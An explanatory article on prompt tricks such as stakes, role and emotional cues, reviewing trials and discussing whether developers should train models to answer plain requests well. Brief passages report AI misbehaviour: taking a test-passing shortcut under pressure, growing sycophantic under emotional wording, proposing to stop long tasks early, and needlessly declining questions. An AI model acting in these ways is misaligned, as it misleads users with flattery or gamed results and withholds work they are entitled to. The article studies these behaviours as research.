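# Training reliable prompt behaviour into language models, or leaving users to find prompt tricks

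## What prompt tricks are and where a developer can act on them

A large language model is a program that continues text. A user types a request, called a prompt, and the model writes an answer. Most requests can be worded in many ways, and the quality of the answer can vary with the wording even when a human reader would take the wordings to mean the same thing. Since chatbots became widely used in late 2022, users have collected phrases that seem to improve answers, and people in the field have argued about whether users should need them.

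Suppose someone pastes a quarterly report into a chatbot and writes, "Summarise this report in 200 words." A colleague pastes in the same report and writes the same request, but adds, "This is very important to my career." The added sentence is one of eleven that Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) put at the end of ordinary test prompts in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They based the sentences on psychological theories of what motivates people to perform well.

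Now suppose the second summary is better, because it mentions a loss that the first one leaves out. The report was the same, so the model could evidently have produced the better summary for the first user too. Who should have seen to that? Users could learn to add such sentences, much as they once learned to put quotation marks around a phrase in a search engine. Or the company behind the model could make sure that the plain request gets the good summary. (How often the extra sentence helps at all is a separate matter: Li and colleagues reported gains, while in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) fixed emotional openings typically moved accuracy only a little.)

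### Four kinds of wording

Much advice about prompting lumps together things that work in different ways. It helps to sort the wording of a request into four kinds.

| Kind of wording | What it could look like in the request for a summary |
|---|---|
| Task information | "It is for new board members who have not seen last year's figures." |
| Stakes cue | "This is very important to my career." |
| Role cue | "You are an expert financial analyst." |
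| Surface form | "Sum up" in place of "summarise"; the instruction after the report instead of before it; an extra blank line |

Task information should change the answer because it changes which answers are good. A summary for new board members needs last year's figures for comparison, and without them it fails those readers even if every sentence is true. *The Death of Prompt Hacks* (Gonzales, 2026) gives two prompts that differ in how much task information they contain. One is "Write about AI in business." The other asks for 700 words for IT leaders on three practical uses of generative AI, names the topics, and tells the model to avoid hype and include the risks. The longer prompt adds what a human writer would have needed to know before starting, without using any special phrase.

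The career sentence fails that test because it doesn't change which summaries are accurate and complete. A summary that leaves out the loss is bad with or without it. The same goes for "you are an expert", since people who leave the phrase out still want a competent answer. As for surface form, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris, in *Prompting Considered Harmful*, a 2024 opinion piece, points to swapped synonyms, minor rephrasings and changes in spacing, punctuation or spelling. A human would ignore these differences, but they can cause major changes in what a model does.

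A prompt trick is wording added to a request that gives no information about the task but is meant to improve the answer. Stakes cues and bare role cues are the usual examples. Surface form usually varies by accident, but it becomes a trick when someone tries twenty layouts and keeps the one that happens to work best. Stakes-sensitivity is a narrower term for a change in the output that a stakes cue causes while the task stays the same.

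A sentence can belong to more than one row of the table. "The board will decide on our funding from this summary" raises the stakes and also tells the model what the readers will use the text for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends such sentences in its guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, saying that the purpose of a request helps the model connect it to relevant information. Role cues can also carry information. In its documentation for a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic suggests telling the model "You are the owner and long-term maintainer of this codebase" and adding that the design is up to it. The model merged duplicated code in under 10 percent of test runs without the sentence and in about 75 percent with it. The sentence assigns a role, but it also gives permission to reorganise the code, which a careful human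 programmer would want before changing somebody else's work, so at least part of the effect is a reasonable response to information.

Effort exhortations, which are instructions to try as hard as possible, with or without a reason, are another awkward case. They contain nothing about the subject of the task, but they do express a preference: the user would rather wait, or pay, than get a quick answer. In work that Anthropic published in July 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview spent 60 hours looking for weaknesses in cryptographic systems. According to Willison, the main human contribution during that time was encouragement not to give up and to find something worth publishing. One message included the complaint that models assume such problems are impossible and so do not try. Li and colleagues' eleven sentences are also mixed. Besides the one about a career, they include encouragement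 such as "believe in your abilities" and requests to "take another look", which are close to ordinary instructions to check the work. An average over all eleven therefore measures something broader than stakes-sensitivity.

### How a model comes to answer a prompt

A developer builds an assistant in stages. The first and largest is pretraining. The developer gathers a vast corpus of web pages, books, computer code and other text, and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the average over the corpus of

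−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it. All the earlier text available to the model stands to the right of the bar. Nothing in the formula separates the part of that text that describes a task from the part that is mere decoration, so a sentence about someone's career can shift the prediction just as a sentence about the audience can.

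Pretraining produces a text predictor, which may continue a question with five more questions because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. In instruction fine-tuning, the developer continues the training on pairs of instructions and good responses. Developers also have people or other models compare answers to the same prompt, then adjust the model towards the preferred answers. For tasks with a checkable result, such as a program that must pass its tests, they can reward the model automatically. The developer chooses how the prompts are worded at each of these stages, and a model trained only on tidy, well-spelled instructions has had less training on untidy or misspelled ones.

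In deployment, the user's request rarely reaches the model alone. The business that runs the product usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before it. *Prompt engineering*, an introduction from the German research institute bidt, says these instructions calibrate the type of response that users get. The software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far, any documents and the new request into one long text, and the model continues that text. The software can also control how much work the model does before answering. Anthropic offers an "effort" setting for this on Claude Fable 5 and recommends "high" as the default for most tasks. A customer who wants more thorough work can raise this setting instead of telling the model that someone's career depends on the answer.

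### Where someone can act

At each stage, somebody can deal with an unwanted reaction to wording. The earliest stage is the pretraining data. If a model reacts to stakes cues because of some pattern in human writing, a developer could try to remove the documents that carry the pattern, rewrite them, or label them so that the model learns to keep the pattern separate from its ordinary behaviour. A change to the corpus affects everything anyone later builds on the model, but it is slow, because the developer has to train a model on the new corpus to learn whether the change helped.

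In fine-tuning, the developer trains an existing model further without changing its original training corpus, for instance by teaching it to give the same good answer to many wordings of one question. This takes far less computation than training a new model from scratch. The aim is to improve the default behaviour, meaning what the model does when the user makes a request with no special wording.

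The product around the model is the quickest layer to change. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, and Willison (2026) found two for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, one from October 2025 and an update from January 2026. Developers use this layer to patch odd habits. In April 2026, the standing instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, prohibited mention of goblins, gremlins, pigeons and various other creatures unless the user's question clearly called for it. Developers also remove old patches. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80 percent of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

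Software can also standardise the wording of a prompt before it reaches the model. Some tools search for a good prompt automatically, given a few examples and a way of scoring the results. Slashdot's *'AI Prompt Engineering Is Dead'* (2024) relays a report that such a search took a couple of hours and almost always beat the best prompt people had found through several days of trial and error. But none of the fixes built into the developer's app help a business that buys access to the bare model and writes its own system prompt.

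The user's own prompt is the remaining place to make a change. A change there affects one request, and every user has to discover it separately. But only the user knows who will read the summary and what those readers have already seen, and better training data can't supply that information.

Developers can often address one fault at several of these points. In very long sessions, Claude Fable 5 occasionally proposes to stop and hand over its work, most often when the surrounding software shows it a countdown of its remaining space. Anthropic first advises changing the product to hide the countdown. Where that is impossible, it suggests adding a reassuring sentence to the prompt saying that plenty of space remains. Anthropic could presumably also train the habit out of a later model, so that neither customers nor users would have to know about it.

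### "A bug, not a feature"

By the winter of 2023–24, people were openly arguing over who should do this work. OpenAI had already published *Prompt engineering* (2023), a guide to the craft of wording prompts for better results. A German translation is dated 20 December 2023. The guide's six strategies include clear instructions, reference texts, splitting a complex task into simpler ones, and giving the model time to "think". Most of this advice concerns task information or the organisation of the work, and little of it is trickery.

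At about the same time, Logan Kilpatrick, who ran OpenAI's relations with outside developers, called prompting "a bug, not a feature". The Decoder reported this in *Prompt engineering is "a bug, not a feature"*, an undated news article that mentions other events from around the turn of the year. Kilpatrick granted that specific prompts can sometimes improve performance by five percent. He predicted that AI systems would take over the "heavy lifting" of writing a detailed prompt, that good results would take a tenth of the effort, and that special prompts would then no longer be worth the trouble.

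Kilpatrick explained the position at more length in February 2024 on *Lenny's Podcast*, in the episode *Inside OpenAI* (2024). Kilpatrick's main complaint was that users leave out context. They forget that the model knows nothing about them or their goals, ask a bare question and get a bare answer. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E already addressed this by expanding requests itself. When a user asked for a picture of a turtle, the system wrote a much fuller description, with a green background and lily pads, and based the image on that. Kilpatrick expected text models to do the same and let the user correct the expanded request. *Deep Dive Prompt Engineering* (2024), from the German technology publisher heise, ties the "bug" remark to the same mechanism. On the podcast, Kilpatrick also said that a trick such as adding a smiley face might improve performance by something like one percent, which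 nobody would notice in an answer of a few sentences, and recommended OpenAI's prompt engineering guide.

Morris wants prompting phased out as quickly as possible, a conclusion much like Kilpatrick's, but describes the problem in nearly the opposite way. Kilpatrick calls prompting "a very human thing", the same effort at clear communication that people make with each other. Morris argues that prompts are not natural language, because models react to differences that a human listener would ignore. The two are mostly discussing different rows of the table, Kilpatrick task information that the user left out and Morris surface form, so their remedies differ. Automatic expansion fills in missing details but may guess them wrong, and Morris objects that users may neither see nor control the rewriting. Morris would rather have systems that ask what the user wants, or menus and templates that show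 what is possible.

Some practitioners doubt that anyone should put much effort into searching for better wording. The software engineer Goedecke writes in *I don't care about your magic prompts* that small changes to a prompt can matter a surprising amount, but still spends far more time giving the model relevant context than polishing the phrasing.

The companies kept using and teaching elaborate prompts. The Decoder contrasted Kilpatrick's forecast with what the large developers were doing that same winter. Google had used a complex prompting procedure to claim a record for Gemini Ultra on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while showing GPT-4's score with a less effective procedure. GPT-4 scored higher when the same procedure was used for both. Google later published a 69-page whitepaper on prompt engineering by Lee Boonstra, which covers role-based prompting among its techniques, according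 to Carly in *How to talk to machines*. OpenAI released a new prompting guide for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Anthropic's advice about telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it owns the code was current in November 2026, nearly three years after Kilpatrick's remark.

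## Testing whether a trick works

Someone has to show that a model reacts to a prompt trick before a developer trains the reaction out or a course teaches users to exploit it. Personal experience is a poor guide because a model rarely gives the same answer twice. If a user gets a weak summary, adds "This is very important to my career" and then gets a better one, the improvement may be due to chance.

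### How to run the test

To test a trick, the tester collects a set of tasks, writes a plain prompt for each, adds the phrase to a copy of each prompt without changing anything else, and scores both sets of answers by the same rule. Both sets of prompts need to cover the same tasks because differences in task difficulty are likely to affect the score far more than the phrase does.

Changing only the phrase can be difficult. *Under Pressure* (2026) describes a trial in which small language models get a coding task with a constraint they cannot honestly meet in general, followed by feedback in one of eight emotional tones. The "pressure" message says that only the visible tests matter that day, but also that "a narrow shortcut is acceptable". A model that takes the shortcut may be responding to the pressure or just to the permission. Another message in the trial says that the whole team and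 senior leadership are watching, which is much closer to a pure stakes cue.

The model also has to answer each question many times, because it normally picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) set the temperature to zero and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each question 100 times per prompt, and the answers still varied. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with doctorates in the subject score about 65 percent. The models' scores depended on the scoring rule. They did best when a bare majority of correct answers counted as a pass, but barely beat random guessing when all 100 answers had to be correct. A tester therefore has to fix the rule before looking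 at the results, since trying several rules afterwards makes it more likely that a useless phrase will appear to work.

How many answers does a test need? By the usual convention, a tester accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect where there is none and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real one. If the model gets a share p₁ of its answers right without the phrase and p₂ with it, each condition needs about

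n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent answers. The 1.96 and the 0.84 come from the normal distribution and stand for the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance. For a rise from 50 to 52 percent, the formula gives about 9,800 answers per condition. For a rise from 50 to 60 percent it gives about 385. So a trial with a few hundred answers can detect a spectacular trick but will usually miss a modest one.

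The 4,950 answers produced by asking 198 questions 25 times each are not all independent, because the 25 answers to one question share that question's quirks. Repeats make the score on those 198 questions more precise, but finding out whether the result carries over to other questions requires asking more questions.

People who look for tricks usually try several. If someone tests nine useless phrases independently at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 percent. A false success is also the result most likely to end up in a list of prompting tips. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent by the number of comparisons, so that each of the nine phrases has to pass at about 0.56 percent. Retesting the winning phrase on new questions also helps.

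Finally, a tester has to allow for the fact that any change in wording can change a model's score. A template is a fixed wording of a task with a slot for different questions, and prompt spread is the gap between a model's scores with the best and worst of several templates for the same task. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found spreads of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. They measured this on LLaMA-2-13B, which is now far out of date, with worked examples in the prompt. Larger models, more examples and instruction fine-tuning did not remove the problem. How well a format worked on one model also only weakly predicted how well it would work on another, so a phrase that passes on one model needs to be tested again on the next.

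More recent figures are much smaller. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Llama 3.3 scored 95.0 percent on school mathematics problems with the original wording, and between 94.6 and 95.1 percent with an emotional sentence in front of the problem. Paraphrasing the prompt lowered the score to between 87.2 and 93.3 percent, though some of that drop may have come from paraphrases that blurred a detail the solution needs. Adding any sentence also changes the template, so a careful tester would try the phrase in several templates and compare it with a neutral sentence of the same length, much as a drug trial uses a placebo.

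### The trials of 2023 and 2024

Li and colleagues tried their eleven sentences on 45 tasks and six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4. Twenty-four of the tasks were fairly simple. The other 21 came from BIG-Bench, a collection of harder tasks, and were scored on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 100 for expert performance. They reported relative gains over the plain prompt of 8 percent on the simple tasks and 115 percent on BIG-Bench.

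Both numbers come from choosing the best of the eleven sentences separately for each task, after seeing the scores. On the simple tasks without worked examples, the plain prompts averaged 51.65 percent, and the best sentence for each task raised that to 55.24. The average sentence raised it to only 51.98, a gain of a third of a point, and lowered the scores of three of the six models, including GPT-4, which fell from 80.75 to 78.96. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average gain rose to about two points.

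Picking the highest-scoring of eleven phrases produces an apparent gain even when none of them works. If each score has a random error of 2 points, the highest will be about 3 points above the true value on average.

The paper's table shows that the 115 percent is the average of two very different rises. With prompts written by people, the best sentences raised the BIG-Bench score from 10.16 to 11.92, or 17 percent. With prompts written by a program, they raised it from 2.39 to 7.47, or 213 percent. The second rise is about five points on a hundred-point scale, which is a large relative gain because the starting score was close to guessing. The career sentence was the best of the eleven on the simple tasks but did poorly on BIG-Bench.

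Li and colleagues also ran a smaller study in which GPT-4 answered 30 questions in free text, including some poems and summaries, once with a plain prompt and once with an emotional one. They asked 106 people to rate both answers for quality, truthfulness and responsibility. The ratings were 10.9 percent higher on average with the emotional prompts, which did worse on only two questions. But everyone rated the same 30 pairs of answers, so having more raters makes the ratings of those pairs more precise without showing what GPT-4 would have written on another run.

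A year later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the opposite approach in *NegativePrompt*, using ten sentences that belittle or provoke the model, for instance by suggesting that a task is beyond its skill. They ran five models on the same 45 tasks. The headline gains, 12.89 and 46.25 percent, again come from the best sentence for each task. Without worked examples, the average sentence lowered the score on the simple tasks from 56.08 to 54.37. With worked examples, it raised the score from 59.47 to 64.15, a gain that doesn't depend on selecting the best sentence for each task.

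That gain is hard to interpret, though. With worked examples and a plain prompt, Llama 2 scored 59.39 in this trial. In Li and colleagues' trial, a model of the same name scored 5.08 on the same 24 tasks. Whatever differed between the two set-ups changed the score over ten times as much as the phrases did. Encouragement and belittlement also both seemed to help, which is a little suspicious. If the emotional content caused the gain, one would expect one to raise scores and the other to lower them at least some of the time.

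### Threats, tips, roles and emotions on exam questions

By 2025 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, had said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this at the Wharton School in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, comparing a plain prompt with eight versions that each added something. One added the career sentence, two offered a tip, of either a thousand or a trillion dollars, and three threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. The other two added a story about a mother who needs cancer treatment and a forwarded email warning that the model would be shut down unless it got the question right in 100 trials out of 100. Five models, among them GPT-4o and o4-mini, answered the 198 GPQA questions and 100 engineering questions from another hard test, MMLU-Pro, 25 times with each prompt.

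Testing eight phrases on five models makes 40 comparisons per test, and luck alone should make about two of them significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers found five significant results on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro. That is more than luck would explain, but the individual results don't give users a method. The email lowered some scores because the Gemini models replied to it instead of answering the question. The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by nearly 10 points and gave no other model a comparable gain. On GPQA, the career sentence changed the same model's score by 4 points, with a p-value of 0.002, and made no significant difference to the other four models. That change would not be significant after a correction for all 40 comparisons, which would require a p-value below 0.00125.

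Scores on individual questions, however, rose by as much as 36 points and fell by as much as 35. Some of this must be noise. On a question that a model gets right half the time, two sets of 25 answers will differ by 36 points or more in the phrase's favour about once in 130 comparisons, and the trial included thousands of such comparisons. But noise can't explain everything. In the earlier trial with 100 runs per question, Meincke and colleagues compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". Scores on some questions differed by up to 60 points, more than eight times the standard error for that many runs. The differences went in both directions and cancelled out over the whole set.

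So a phrase can greatly change the answer to a particular question and still be useless as advice, because a user who does not already know the right answer cannot tell whether "please" helps on that question.

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether roles improve exam accuracy by giving six models eight expert roles, such as "world-class expert in physics", and three ignorant ones. No expert role reliably improved accuracy on GPQA, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy rose about 9 points with the engineering role. Ignorant roles often lowered accuracy. The role of a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese did so in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. When playing an expert in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined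 to answer in about 10 of every 25 attempts, typically saying it lacked the expertise. Lennart Meincke, who worked on the study, told the magazine that people had expected roles to help when chatbots first came out, "but it matters less today".

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* studied the effect of the user's mood by putting short sentences expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise in front of questions from six tests and running them on three models. The average effect was small and did not depend much on the wording. On medical questions, changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little difference, and sentences written by people had about the same effect as sentences written by GPT-4o. Results varied most on a test of social reasoning, where somebody's feelings could plausibly be relevant, but even there no emotion helped consistently.

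EmotionRL, a method from the same work, tries to exploit the differences between questions. The model first answers every training question with each of six emotions, and the correct answers are recorded. A small neural network then learns to predict from a question's text which emotion will help, and picks one for each new question. On five tests, EmotionRL matched or beat the average of the fixed emotions. The test questions were new to the network, so the selection was fair, unlike picking the best of eleven sentences. The result suggests that the swings on single questions are partly predictable. It doesn't show that the emotional content matters, because EmotionRL was compared with the plain prompt and the fixed emotional prompts, not with neutral alternatives. A network choosing among six neutral sentences might do equally well, since ordinary changes of wording can also change answers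 considerably. The method also needs questions with known answers, which developers have but users usually lack.

A prompt trick may change more than accuracy. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, Patel and Liang (2026) found that positive emotional wording made answers more accurate and less toxic but also more sycophantic, meaning the model agreed with or flattered the user more. A tester who measured only accuracy would have counted the wording as a success and missed the increase in sycophancy.

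### Motivation in open-ended tasks

Most requests to chatbots aren't multiple-choice questions. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put one of ten motivating or demotivating statements before each of 1,305 small tasks, including programming, creative writing and summaries. Five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did the tasks. GPT-4o then graded the answers from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, including apparent effort.

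Demotivating statements that the task was meaningless or futile lowered effort, overall quality and length on every model. The motivating statements gave mixed results, and where they helped, they raised apparent effort more than quality. The main exception was the threat of losing money, which raised both effort and quality more than the promise of a $1,000 reward did on every model except Llama 3.1.

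The futility statement includes the phrase "no point in trying hard", so a model that then writes less may simply be following an implied instruction to make less effort. That would explain the negative result without a theory of motivation.

Nahum and colleagues also let the models choose between two tasks. When one task carried a reward, the models picked it 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when neither task carried a statement. The same reward did not reliably make them do a task better. The next trial directly examined this difference between choice and performance.

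### Exhortations and preferred outcomes

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. They used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and four writing tasks: short essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English. They call each of the 28 combinations of model and task a cell.

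Zhou and Ackerman began by measuring the models' preferences. Each model chose thousands of times between two outcomes, for example saving 60 people from one country or 60 from another. From these choices they fitted a score for every outcome, so that a larger gap between two scores meant a higher probability of choosing the higher-scoring one. The scores predicted 94 percent of the choices held back from the fitting, so by this measure the models had stable preferences.

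Each model then wrote texts in response to pairs of prompts. Each prompt told the model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won. The two prompts in a pair were identical except that one offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three smaller models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged each pair of texts in both orders without seeing the offers, and the majority decided the winner. If preferences motivate a model, the texts written for preferred outcomes should win clearly more than half the time.

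They won 51.2 percent, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 cells showed a reliable effect. A wider gap between the outcomes made no difference, and on the essay task, neither did letting the models reason before writing. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not produce better texts than a competition with nothing at stake. The judges also called more than half of the 8,400 pairs a tie, and the win rate leaves those pairs out.

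A null result like this could mean that the models always write equally well, or that the judges can't tell good from bad. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three more comparisons with the same tasks and judges. In the first, both prompts offered money for a children's hospital, but only one ended with an instruction to make the greatest possible effort. In the second, the prompt ended by describing the writer as either "world-class" or "skilled". The third compared a harmful outcome with no outcome. The table shows how often the first-named version won, in percent, with ties left out.

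| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort exhortation against none | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Preferred against less preferred outcome | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Harmful outcome against none | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 |

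The exhortation had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 cells after correction for the 28 comparisons, and all three exceptions were translations. This is the strongest result in favour of any prompt trick in these trials. The role cue had a reliable effect in 10 cells. Harmful outcomes made the writing worse, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed the cases where a model refused the task.

The exhortation combined an instruction to try hard with a stakes cue, because it also stressed how important the competition was and how necessary it was to do well. The trial can't show how much each part contributed. The preferred outcomes, which were good causes, had no effect on their own, which suggests that the instruction accounted for most of the effect. But funding a distant charity is a different kind of stake from being told that the current text has to be good. Separating the two parts would require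 testing four versions, with and without the instruction and with and without the talk of importance. Until then, the result supports telling a model to do its best but provides little evidence for telling it that someone's career depends on the answer.

### Why the trials seem to disagree

Threats, tips and roles do almost nothing on exam questions, while an exhortation wins three quarters of writing contests. One likely reason is that essays leave far more room for improvement than multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice score depends only on which letter the model picks. Extra effort won't supply a fact the model doesn't know and isn't needed for one it can recall from a plain prompt, so it helps only when more careful work would correct a wrong answer. Almost any essay, however, could use a better example or a clearer ending.

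The table fits this explanation. The exhortation helped least with translations, where the Chinese text already determines most of the answer's content. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports a similar split for role cues. Even the shortest expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 71.6 to 68.0 percent. On MT-Bench, where a model grades free-text answers out of 10, long expert roles raised scores in five of eight categories, including writing.

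The other three categories are a problem for the explanation, because answers about coding, mathematics and the humanities are also free text, yet expert roles lowered those scores, by 0.65 points for coding. Hu and colleagues think a role helps where the score depends on style and format, which models learn in post-training, and hurts where it depends on exact recall or strict logic from pretraining. Open-endedness is clearly not sufficient, since preferred outcomes failed on essays and most of Nahum and colleagues' motivating statements gave mixed results on open tasks. The phrase apparently also has to ask for better work.

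None of these trials tested the same exhortation on the same models with both kinds of task. Zhou and Ackerman ran some tests with definite answers, but only with the preferred outcomes. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, for example, models solved 57.7 percent of problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5 percent for a less preferred one and 57.3 percent for none. The contrast between exams and essays therefore comes from trials with different phrases, models and scoring, and the explanation for it remains a plausible guess.

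The exhortation may have made the texts more appealing to judges without making them better. On average, it made essays 17 words longer, grant abstracts 14 words longer and incident reports 66 words longer. Judges tended to prefer the longer text in all three tasks, so a model could win by padding.

Padding probably doesn't explain the whole effect. After Zhou and Ackerman adjusted for length, essays still had more in-depth arguments and incident reports still contained more concrete proposed actions, each by about 0.4 standard deviations. The exhortation won 61.8 percent of translation contests and the "world-class" cue won 74.4 percent of essay contests, although in neither case was length among the features that both increased noticeably and were favoured by the judges.

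Judges might also overvalue things other than length. The exhortation increased the use of rare words by about 10 per thousand in essays and grant abstracts, and the panel favoured those as well. Another language model rated the specific qualities, so a shared preference for elaborate prose could affect all the scores. Hu and colleagues give a possible example. Asked for an email requesting feedback on a quarterly report, a model with a writing role added a subject line, a courteous opening and a list of points to comment on, and its grade rose from 7 to 9. A busy supervisor might have preferred the two-sentence version. Using human readers, or requiring both texts to be the same length, would help to settle the question. In these trials, only Li and colleagues collected human ratings, in 2023 and mostly from students.

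Researchers can also measure effort without a judge. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how many times AI agents tried to send money to various recipients before giving up, using a payment tool that always returned an error. Separately, the models rated how much they would like a donation to each recipient, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated with the number of attempts, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's finding that preferences have no effect on effort, but the set-ups differ in several ways. In *Value Leakage*, the payment was the task itself and not a prize for doing something else well, and the models were stronger than those Zhou and Ackerman could afford to test. The recipients may also have differed in ways other than how much the models liked them. An agent that finds a recipient suspicious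 has a good reason to stop after the first error, and would presumably give that recipient a low rating too.

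## Deciding which reactions are faults and setting the target

A trial can show that a model reacts to some wording, but the developer still has to decide whether the reaction is a fault. Training a model to ignore stakes altogether would be dangerous. Suppose a parent asks how much liquid painkiller to give and adds, "The dose is for an infant." A pharmacist would ask for the child's weight, check the strength printed on the bottle and perhaps send the parent to a doctor. A model should be at least as careful. But if an office worker asks for the total of a column of expenses and adds, "I will lose my job if this is wrong," the added sentence doesn't change the total, so a model that adds correctly only after reading it has a fault.

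### A rule for telling faults from good sense

A usable rule is to ask whether a competent, careful person would deliver something different after learning what a sentence in the prompt says. If so, the model's output should change in the same way. If not, a systematic change is a fault, even if it improves the output, because people who leave the sentence out get worse work than the model can do.

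| Request | Added sentence | What a competent, careful person would deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Add up these expenses | "I will lose my job if this is wrong." | The same total |
| Summarise this report | "This is very important to my career." | The same summary |
| How much painkiller should I give? | "The dose is for an infant." | A different dose, after asking for the child's weight and the strength of the product |
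| Convert this dose from milligrams to millilitres | "Nobody will check this before the injection." | The same number, with the working shown and a warning to have someone check it |
| Is this chatbot's answer safe? | "A low score will get the chatbot shut down." | The same verdict |

The rule should refer to a careful person rather than a typical one, because many people check a sum twice only when threatened. A rule based on typical behaviour would excuse the reaction that the developer wants to remove.

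A decent objection to the first two rows is that even careful people have limited time and spend more of it on work that matters more. On that view, the career sentence is a clumsy request for extra effort, and a model that responds to it has understood the user correctly. This is hard to believe when the task is a sum, but more plausible when it is a long report, which more work would nearly always improve. A developer can offer an effort setting, as Anthropic does, so that the model doesn't have to guess how much work a user wants.

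The rule also leaves some cases open. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured what share of expected money models would give up to avoid a gamble. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, it rose from about 5 percent at the lowest stakes to roughly 15 percent at $10 million. Whether this is a fault depends on whose money it is. An adviser looking after a family's savings should probably become more cautious as the sums grow. An investment fund that can absorb the losses may want the same attitude at every scale, and a manager who tested the model with a small sum would not expect it to be more cautious with a large one. A careful person would ask whose money it is, because that is information about the task.

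### Correctness and caution are separate requirements

The dose conversion in the table shows why a single target won't do. The number should stay the same while the care around it increases. It is clearer to set two requirements:

- Prompts that ask for the same thing should get equally correct answers, whatever they say about the stakes.
- Where a mistake would have worse consequences, the model should check more, admit doubt sooner or decline to answer sooner, to a degree that fits the consequences.

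Some simple arithmetic shows how these fit together. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, imagine a model that gains one point for a correct answer, loses λ points for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining. If its probability of being right is c, answering is worth c − λ(1 − c) points on average. That is at least zero when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

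With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the model should answer if it is at least 50 percent sure. With a penalty of nine points, it should answer only if it is at least 90 percent sure. A model that is 80 percent sure should therefore answer in the first case and decline in the second, although its best guess and confidence are the same in both.

Declining also hurts the user, who still needs an answer from somewhere. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a penalty for this. If a wrong answer loses L points and an unnecessary refusal loses R, the confidence threshold for answering becomes (L − R) / (1 + L). With L at 9 and R at 2, the model should answer once it is 70 percent sure. A model that refuses every medical question fails the second requirement, just as a reckless model does.

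A single accuracy score can hide which requirement a model fails. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two small models on a test of when to call an outside tool. Their accuracies were almost identical, at 65 and 64 percent, but Gemma 2 9B rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, often needlessly. Dong and colleagues separate the two problems with formulas from signal-detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty:

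d′ = z(H) − z(F) and b = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

H is the share of cases needing action in which the model acts, F is the share of other cases in which it acts, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model tells the two kinds of case apart better, and a lower b means it acts more readily.

Suppose the action is asking for a second check. A model that asks in 84 percent of dangerous cases and 16 percent of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2 and a b of 0. One that asks in 98 percent and 50 percent also has a d′ of about 2, but its b is about −1. The second model asks more readily but is no better at spotting danger. Dong and colleagues shifted this readiness in four open models by further training, without significantly changing d′, so a developer can sometimes adjust one without the other.

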